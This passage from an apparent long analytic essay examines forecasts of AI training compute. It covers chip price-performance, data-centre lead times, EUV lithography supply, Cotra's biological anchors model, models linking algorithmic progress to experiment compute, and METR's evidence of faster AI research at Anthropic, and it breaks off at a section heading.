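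The equation ties growth in price-performance to growth in research spending, a link that Cotra's curve leaves out. Far from the cap, and with φ positive, H can grow at a steady rate only if rising research spending makes up for the increasing difficulty. Its long-run growth rate is λ/φ times the growth rate of that spending. If research spending slowed from 20% growth a year to 3%, growth in price-performance would eventually fall by about 84%, whatever the values of λ and φ. A plateau in AI spending could therefore slow price-performance growth some years later, if it also slowed chip research. It might not, since chipmakers also earn money from phones and ordinary computers. But treating AI spending and price-performance as independent, as Cotra and the worked examples above do, is probably too optimistic.

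### What 49% a year since 2023 implies

Price-performance has recently grown faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated price-performance by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, using data on 24 chips from 2023 to 2025.

Earlier measurements of the growth rate were lower. In a dataset of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, the same figure Cotra chose. Rahman (2024) found that performance per dollar improved by around 30% each year.

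| Hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Fastest GPUs, 2006–2021 | 26% | 2.95 years |
| GPUs common in machine learning, 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Rahman's estimate of October 2024 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

Over ten years, growth in price-performance of 32% a year makes computation 16 times cheaper, and growth of 49% a year makes it 54 times cheaper.

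Carrying the 49% into the 2030s would be a mistake, because nearly all of it comes from one change of chip generation. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The confidence interval comes from resampling twelve quarters that contain only this one change, so it doesn't measure how much one generation differs from another. The estimate also depends on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper than the line between those endpoints.

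By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending, and the average dollar bought about as much performance as a dollar spent on the GB300, the best Blackwell chip in the data. Buyers therefore had little left to gain from switching the rest of their spending to Blackwell. Further growth in price-performance has to come from new chips, lower prices or a move away from Nvidia. The gain from leaving Nvidia could be large, as Google's TPU v6e offers two and a half times the average performance per dollar. But Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Cutting out that profit would raise price-performance only once, as the switch to Blackwell did.

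A longer comparison offers some support for the higher rate. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016, and that is also a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Part of this gain cannot be repeated either, because the P100 had no dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices and Nvidia began adding them the following year. If this specialisation accounts for the sixfold gain that Cotra expected from it, the rest of the improvement comes to about 22% a year. The actual share due to specialisation is unknown, but a forecaster who uses 49% for the 2030s is assuming that designers will find new improvements that are just as large.

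### Is the forecast only Moore's law?

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the conclusion of the biological anchors model depends mostly on the assumption that Moore's law continues. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any requirement, even one based on repeating all of evolution. On this view, the model's elaborate work on brains and genomes adds little.

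Scott Alexander answered this criticism in Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He accepted that the model needs Moore's law to last until developers have enough compute, but called this one of many background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first. He argued that the model is still useful because it calculates a date given those assumptions. He added that AI now seems on track to reach the required compute before Moore's law breaks down, so the question hardly mattered. He agreed more generally that a complicated model can depend heavily on one or two weakly supported numbers, as this one did on algorithmic progress.

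The comparison with a meteor is weak because a meteor strike is very unlikely, whereas the chip industry's own roadmap has miniaturisation levelling off around 2028. Alexander's claim about timing is stronger, but whether it holds depends on the size of the requirement.

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year from GPT-4 until the start of 2030, and algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020. The largest run at that point would use about 10³⁰ FLOP, equivalent to nearly 10³⁵ at 2020 efficiency. From 2030, spending grows 3% a year. The table gives the further wait in years, with price-performance either growing 1.49x a year or not at all. "Slow software" means algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, within the range Cotra assumed.

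| Requirement (FLOP at 2020 efficiency) | Software 3x a year, chips improving | Software 3x a year, chips flat | Slow software, chips improving | Slow software, chips flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁴ | met before 2030 | met before 2030 | met before 2030 | met before 2030 |
| 10³⁶ | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 10³⁸ | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10 | 24 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 7.8 | 11 | 17 | 39 |

Alexander's reply holds for requirements up to about 10³⁵, because developers meet them while spending is still growing. Hadshar makes a similar point about Cotra's model, in which low requirements are compatible with very short timelines even under pessimistic price forecasts. Alexander's reply also nearly holds at 10³⁶, Davidson's median, where a complete halt in chip progress adds about seven months to the timeline if software keeps improving at the same pace.

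With slow software progress, the same halt delays the forecast date by five years if the training requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP and by 22 years if it is 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra's model gave weight to requirements of that size, including the evolution hypothesis, which is above 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and combined them with slow algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist was largely right about that part of her forecast, since most of the remaining growth had to come from cheaper chips, and Cotra had no specific reason to expect them after 2040.

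## Chip supply, construction time and other physical limits on growth

A spending ceiling limits how many chips developers can buy. Developers also need manufacturers to make those chips and data centers with enough electricity to run them. These physical limits can slow growth even while investors still have plenty of money, so forecasts based on them often start the slowdown before 2030.

Although training compute depends on factories, it has grown 4x a year. Epoch AI noted that this is faster than mobile phones (2x a year), solar power (1.5x) and genome sequencing (3.3x) grew during their fastest periods.

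### Construction time

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow because larger projects have longer lead times, meaning a longer wait between planning and use. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next one. They learn little until the chips are running and the resulting model is on sale, so longer lead times delay each decision.

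| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

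From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth, 67 times as much (1.8 orders of magnitude), after 5.3 years, in late 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho estimated that it would reach that amount around 2035.

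Adding the extra 1.8 years of lead time once would give only 2032. To reach 2035, the delays have to accumulate, with each round of investment waiting for the results of the one before. Edelman and Ho give no formula for this, but a simple one reproduces their date. Suppose compute grows by the same factor in every investment cycle, while the cycles get longer:

years = (x + k·x² / 2L) ÷ g

Here x is the distance in orders of magnitude (1.8), g is the current growth rate (0.34 OOM a year), L is the length of a cycle today and k is the number of years each OOM adds to it. If k is one year and L is 14 months, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives at the start of 2035, and growth has fallen from 2.2x to about 1.4x a year by then. If L is two and a half years, as the table suggests for a company of OpenAI's size, the cluster arrives in late 2032, because an extra year matters less when the cycle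 is already long. On this reading, a five-year delay is near the high end of what their own lead times support.

More recent evidence also points to a shorter delay. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion including chips. Lead time therefore rises from about 1.5 years at $3 billion to 2.1 years at $50 billion, or half a year per OOM. This is within the range Edelman and Ho considered. They gave the increase as a year in one place and eight months in another, and thought four months plausible. With k at half a year and L at 14 months, the formula gives late 2032.

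They expected Meta's Hyperion data centre, one of their examples, to exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. In Epoch AI's data, it is now projected to reach 1.7 gigawatts in January 2028, about two years earlier.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, so its growth has not slowed yet. It may slow somewhat, since OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 implies growth of about 2.5x a year if that means 12 gigawatts.

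None of this tests the last row of the table, which accounts for most of the delay on the way to a trillion dollars. Developers can shorten data centre construction. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, and Patel says Amazon has built data centres in eight months. But a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, and permits can add more time.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

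Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated chip supply for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project. He counted chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the processing performance of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. His growth rate for the leading company has three parts:

chip efficiency (1.35x) × chip production (1.65x) × the company's share of all AI chips (1.5x) ≈ 3.4x a year

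Gains in chip efficiency (performance per unit of chip area) and production (total chip area manufactured) increase the world's stock of AI compute about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20%.

Dean based the production figure on packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which he expected to be the tightest parts of the supply chain. He thought manufacturers would double their capacity each year, but that newer products would be harder to make, so he divided that growth factor by 1.2.

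AI at first used too few silicon wafers for their supply to limit growth. In 2023 AI chips took at most 3% of the output of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. After that he expected wafers to become scarce and growth in chip production to fall from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. If chips keep improving 1.35x a year, the computing power of each year's new chips then grows about 1.7x a year.

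His forecast of a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers had sold about 20 million, of which 12 to 16 million were running. But growth was faster than he expected. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's compute grew more than 4x, from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI finds that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Growth in new supply has slowed from a peak of roughly 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x a year now.

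### Why lithography could become the limit

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints a circuit pattern onto a wafer. A machine uses light to project the pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

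Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells commercial EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A second seller of these machines is probably many years away. The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate that China will have EUV machines in large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044, although it listed reasons why China could be faster or slower.

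In a March 2026 interview, Patel calculated how many EUV machines it takes to make AI chips. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometre process, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other chips, mostly memory, bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time manages about 590,000 passes a year, so supplying a gigawatt of chips each year takes about three and a half machines.

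Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of these machines. Patel expects ASML to deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would bring the total to about 700. If chipmakers used all of them for AI, they could produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

This limit involves surprisingly little money. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt they supply costs $50 billion. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes a similar point about fabs, which cost so little compared with AI hardware that Nvidia could pay for whole new generations of them. Patel says the limit exists because ASML's suppliers have not tried to expand on this scale, need a long time to do it, and mostly don't believe the demand forecasts. If he is right, the limit is fairly firm until about 2030 and much less so afterwards, because suppliers who become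 convinced in 2027 could have new capacity in the early 2030s. Patel also left out improvements in the machines, which could be large, since he says the newest ones are more than twice as capable as the first.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, predicts a slowdown in compute growth and attributes it mainly to EUV lithography. The world's AI compute, measured by the electrical power of its data centres, grew 3.4x a year historically and now grows about 2.2x a year. The forecast is for growth to slow to 1.25x a year by 2031, with the total rising from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to 373 gigawatts in 2031.

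The Europe 2031 forecast draws on supply projections from the AI Futures Project, which has become less optimistic. In April 2025 the group projected 435 gigawatts for 2030, but a draft of the forecast reports that the group's newer projection is 300 gigawatts. At growth of 1.25x a year, going from 300 to 435 takes about 20 months, so the revision delays the same amount of compute until the second half of 2032. The Europe 2031 team extended the new projection by one year using an S-shaped logistic curve.

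The team checked the result against the potential output of EUV machines, which it calculated could supply 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 to 2031 if they made only AI chips, or 390 to 430 if half their capacity went to AI. Patel's figures reproduce that range. The table starts with 275 machines, adds the deliveries he expects (with 2028 and 2029 interpolated) and counts only machines in place at the start of each year. The last two columns assume that AI's share of EUV capacity stays at 46%, the share that gives growth of 2.2x in 2026.

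| Year | EUV machines at start | Possible output (GW) | AI compute at year's end (GW) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 79 | 66 | 2.2x |
| 2027 | 345 | 99 | 112 | 1.7x |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 | 168 | 1.5x |
| 2029 | 510 | 146 | 235 | 1.4x |
| 2030 | 605 | 173 | 314 | 1.3x |
| 2031 | 705 | 201 | 407 | 1.3x |

Possible output totals about 820 gigawatts, the middle of the team's range. A fixed share of EUV capacity produces almost the same slowdown as the AI Futures Project's forecast, with 314 gigawatts in 2030 compared with the forecast's 300. Most of the fall in growth comes in 2027 and 2028.

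The forecast therefore depends heavily on AI's share of EUV capacity. If the share rose steadily from 46% to 80%, the total would reach about 575 gigawatts in 2031 and would still grow 1.4x that year. Patel doubts that much more capacity can shift to AI. Makers of phones and personal computers used to account for most of the semiconductor industry, and he says they have no capacity left to give up. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the biggest memory maker. But his calculation for 2030 still assumes some output for phones and computers, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those devices.

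The logistic curve is a poor guide beyond 2031. A curve through 30, 300 and 373 gigawatts levels off at about 520 gigawatts, but the lithography figures don't imply a plateau, since ASML would still be adding 100 machines a year.

Growth in gigawatts also understates growth in computation, because newer chips do more with the same power. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, growth of 1.25x a year in gigawatts means growth of about 1.6x a year in computation. That is close to the 1.7x that Dean's figures imply for the years after 2027.

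### Gains that can happen only once

Much of the recent growth in training compute came from using a larger share of existing resources, and this kind of growth has to stop as that share approaches 100%.

Longer training runs are one example, and the nine-month limit that Epoch AI put on them follows from a short calculation. If chips and algorithms improve by a combined factor of m a year, a run of T years that ends on a fixed date achieves an amount proportional to T × m^(−T). That is greatest when

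T = 1 / ln(m)

With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, m is 4.05 and the best length, T, is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improve only 2x a year, the best length rises to about 12 months, which gives developers one more gain of 1.4x.

AI's growing share of wafers is another temporary source of growth. Dean expected TSMC's advanced capacity to expand only about 15% a year while AI chip production grew 1.65x a year, so AI's share of that capacity would have to grow about 1.4x a year. According to figures from Patel's firm, Nvidia alone would account for around 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, and going from 70% to 100% would be one more 1.4x increase.

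The leading companies' share of AI chips can still grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, leaving little room for further growth by 2030. But Google, Meta and xAI also want more chips, and the five companies together probably had a little under half of the total. If all five quadrupled their compute every year, they would have every AI chip in the world before the end of 2028.

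Combining Dean's projections with Epoch AI's trend in run length comes close to the measured growth in training compute of 5x a year:

| Source of growth | Per year | OOM per year | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | 1.35x | 0.13 | no fixed date |
| New wafer capacity | 1.15x | 0.06 | no fixed date |
| Larger share of wafers used for AI | 1.43x | 0.16 | around 2027 |
| Leading company's larger share of AI chips | 1.5x | 0.18 | 2028–2030 |
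| Longer training runs | 1.4x | 0.15 | around 2027 |
| All together | 4.7x | 0.67 | |

About 70% of this growth comes from the three temporary sources. The other two alone give 1.55x a year, or 1.7x if wafer capacity grows 1.25x a year, the rate Dean expected for chip production after 2027. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* gets a similar figure, 1.4x a year, from spending rather than factories.

The dates of the slowdown are less certain than the growth rates, because developers can temporarily replace one source of growth with another, for instance by training on more chips once runs stop getting longer.

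### From the stock of chips to one training run

A forecast of chip production needs two conversions before it can serve as a forecast of training compute. Production first has to become a stock, because developers go on using chips for years after they buy them. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock grows by a factor of

1 + (new chips ÷ existing stock)

In Dean's forecast, manufacturers make 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and the total stock reaches 100 million. If production then stayed at 60 million a year, the stock would still grow 1.6x in 2028, 1.4x in 2029 and 1.3x in 2030. A plateau in production would therefore slow the stock's growth gradually.

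The stock then has to become a single run:

training compute = stock × company's share × share of its chips on the run × speed per chip × utilisation × run length

Dean assumes that the leading company will have 20% of the world's chips at the end of 2027 and will use about a fifth of them for training, 35% for research experiments and 20% for generating synthetic data. The training share comes to 4 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI expects at Hyperion in January 2028 (3.7 million). Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Dean assumes 40% utilisation. A single training run on all of them for 8.6 months would therefore use 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 gives 4.5 × 10²⁸ for the same date, so the two methods give similar results as long as the temporary gains last.

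If all three temporary gains end in 2027 and compute then grows 1.7x a year, the largest training run at the end of 2030 would use about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with 5.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP under the 5x-a-year trend.

The gigawatt forecasts give nearly the same result. If a frontier run still occupies 2.5% of installed capacity in 2030, it will draw 7.5 of the 300 gigawatts. This is within the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, expects for the largest run that year. OpenAI's data centres needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. If efficiency improves at its usual rate, they will need about 0.31 kilowatts in 2030, and 7.5 gigawatts will power 24 million H100-equivalents. Over 8.6 months at 40% utilisation, these would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

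On the 5x trend, a run of that size would arrive at the end of 2028, so the largest run at the end of 2030 would be two years behind the trend. The worked examples in earlier sections keep the 5x trend until the start of 2030. A model that does this would begin its slowdown with about ten times as much training compute as these supply forecasts allow.

The share of chips that go to the largest run is the least certain term in the conversion from chip supply to training compute, and a government could change that share abruptly. Epoch AI considered an American national project that pooled $244 billion of chip investment a year for three years. A 100-day run on those chips would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about two years ahead of the existing trend. After pooling, the share would have little room to rise further, so later runs could not grow much faster than the national stock of chips.

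## Whether software progress slows when compute does

If the supply forecasts are right, training compute will be growing only 1.5x to 1.7x a year by the end of the decade. At their current rate of improvement, about 3x a year, algorithms would then contribute more to the growth of effective compute than chips do. A forecaster can treat algorithmic progress as independent of chip supply, or make it depend on experiment compute, so that a slowdown in chips slows software too.

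The worked example in the opening section assumed that algorithmic progress keeps its pace when compute growth slows. Under that assumption, the 2030 slowdown delayed a milestone 3 OOM of effective compute away by only two years, to mid-2034. If algorithmic progress instead slows in the same proportion as compute, effective compute grows by 0.30 OOM a year and the milestone slips to early 2040, five and a half years later.

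### Software on its own clock

In Cotra's biological anchors report, the compute needed to train a transformative model halves every 2 to 3.5 years until it reaches a limit. This decline depends only on the date, so a collapse in spending on chips would not change this part of her forecast.

Her main evidence, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that the best model of 2019 could match the performance of AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, with 44 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved at a similar rate for 21 years, and a survey of six other areas suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

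Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than most of this evidence suggested, because the evidence came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks that researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her timeline model.

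Her rate comes to about 30% a year, while Astral Codex Ten puts actual progress at about 200%. It attributes the gap to her use of AlexNet as a yardstick, because progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. Using the higher rate makes her forecast much earlier, but software progress in the forecast still doesn't depend on compute. Her evidence can't show whether that is realistic, since researchers' computers were getting faster throughout the periods she used.

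### Software that depends on experiments

Researchers find better algorithms partly by trial and error, and the trials need chips. Whitfill and colleagues built a model around this with two equations. One converts effective compute into a time horizon, and the other describes how algorithms improve:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability, in minutes.
- C is training compute and E is experiment compute.
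- A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute.
- F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The model initially assumes only that it is smooth.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, and ∝ means "is proportional to".
- λ measures how strongly progress responds to more experiments.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

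Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, and past improvements lower it because the easy ideas are gone. If experiment compute grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, with E^λ and A^β growing equally fast. Therefore

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The growth of the horizon is the growth of effective compute multiplied by γ, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers always split their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E grow at the same rate, and

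growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

As long as γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues infer from two trends that γ is constant. METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon measure, found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over nearly the same period, OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate, according to Whitfill's team's estimates from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. If both rates are constant, the equation requires γ to be constant too, which makes F a power law.

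They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on related work on OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, while a tenfold increase in research compute makes it 7.7 times longer once algorithms have fully improved in response.

The trends in the horizon and compute don't show that compute drives algorithmic progress. Both would have followed the same straight lines on a log plot if algorithms had improved at a constant rate regardless of compute. The claim that software progress slows when compute growth does comes from the ideas equation, which the team assumed.

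The model also assumes that software progress slows as soon as compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by noting that at current growth rates, half of any adjustment takes only months. The adjustment would take longer after a severe slowdown. If λ is 1 and compute growth drops suddenly from 5x to 1.5x a year, software progress completes about two-thirds of its slowdown in the first year and the rest over several more. Compared with an immediate slowdown, the extra progress improves efficiency about 3.7-fold, which shortens a long delay by nearly two years.

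### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come from compute alone. If F is a power law, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

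The 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size fell as the models got larger. Developers of the models in METR's data probably kept that ratio closer to constant. The team therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training loss. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling off remained. A curve that allows for levelling off fits better, with an R² of 0.972.

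The results support a power law, at least approximately, but they aren't evidence for the ideas equation, because comparing AI models that use the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would fit equally well.

They also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Epoch AI warns that all such estimates are fragile, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

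Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. If so, software progress would depend on training compute as well as on experiments, because developers would gain less from existing ideas if training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold in a run of 10²⁵. He expects the effect on forecasts to be small if companies remeasure their progress every few months, since compute changes little between measurements. Companies have not published the data that would settle this.

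### What OpenAI's 2025 plans imply

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute grows at the rate projected for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

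This slowdown delays AI's ability to complete one-month tasks by four years at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80%, as given in the opening section. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only two years.

The delay is two years longer for a one-month horizon than for a one-week horizon. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so the horizon has to double twice to get from one to the other. Each doubling after the slowdown therefore takes about a year longer than before, or roughly 19 months instead of seven.

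If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling off suggests they might, the delays get longer, because each further increase in the horizon takes more compute than the last and more of that compute has to come after growth has slowed. With the best-fitting curve, the delay in reaching one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

Recent measurements shorten the projected delays, because AI has come closer to these milestones than the paper's trend implied. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, can complete tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability and 70 minutes with 80%. If these task lengths double every seven months, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in spring 2028, soon after the projected slowdown begins. If each doubling instead takes 19 months from the start of 2028, AI reaches that milestone only about half a year later. Reaching one-month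 tasks at 80% reliability is delayed by about four years, to early 2034.

A constant seven-month doubling may be out of date. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in METR's 50% horizon had accelerated rather than followed a single trend since 2023. In this and the two other measures that sped up, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. This evidence undermines the assumption of constant growth from which Whitfill and colleagues derived a constant γ. More recent horizons are also harder to estimate. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

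Newer spending plans have changed the outlook for compute growth less. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026, enough for another year of roughly 4x growth in computing power. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies slightly slower growth, perhaps 3.3x a year on average from the end of 2025. Going from 4x to 3.3x lowers the growth rate by about an eighth, and in the model the horizon's growth rate falls by the same proportion. These plans also include compute for serving customers, so research compute could grow faster or slower than the total. The plans extend only to 2027, so they don't change the likelihood of the slowdown after 2028.

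### Adding researchers

The ideas equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the main constraint, so more researchers, human or AI, would not speed up progress. They note that this excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips.

An appendix relaxes the assumption by replacing E in the ideas equation with a mixture of compute and labour:

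E^(1−α) × L^α

L is research labour and α is its weight, which related work on OpenAI estimates at about 0.67. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6x a year. If that growth continues, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Labour has twice the weight of experiment compute, but staff numbers grow so slowly that they account for only about a tenth of the horizon's growth. The appendix therefore tests the assumption for a company that hires people at the usual rate, but not for one whose AI systems do a growing share of the research.

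### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far that research labour also limits progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

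The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

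METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't fully check that reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The original Whitfill model, which leaves out labour, does not easily account for this. In that model, progress can double in speed only if the growth rate of research compute doubles, for example from 4x to 16x a year. Anthropic's data centre power was on course to grow about fourfold in 2026, and its computing power perhaps fivefold because of efficiency gains. For its research compute to grow 16x, Anthropic would have had to triple the share of compute it spends on research.

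Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more research labour the doubling in the overall pace would require. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms had to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before (3.5 times with the growth rates in the opening section). She widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, so she put the increase needed by now at around 10-fold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about 12-fold.

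Experiment compute may explain more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise together and the acceleration is attributed to them in those proportions, AI's share falls from 80% to 44%. This argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and the company may not have found enough spare chips to act on them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes instead that labour growth accelerated and compute growth did not.

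The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause of the speed-up. In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he noted that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and he suggested that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training, only later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but thinks AI's help explains most of the current pace. A single change in training method should raise the pace only once, so continued acceleration would make AI assistance the more likely explanation.

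### After the slowdown

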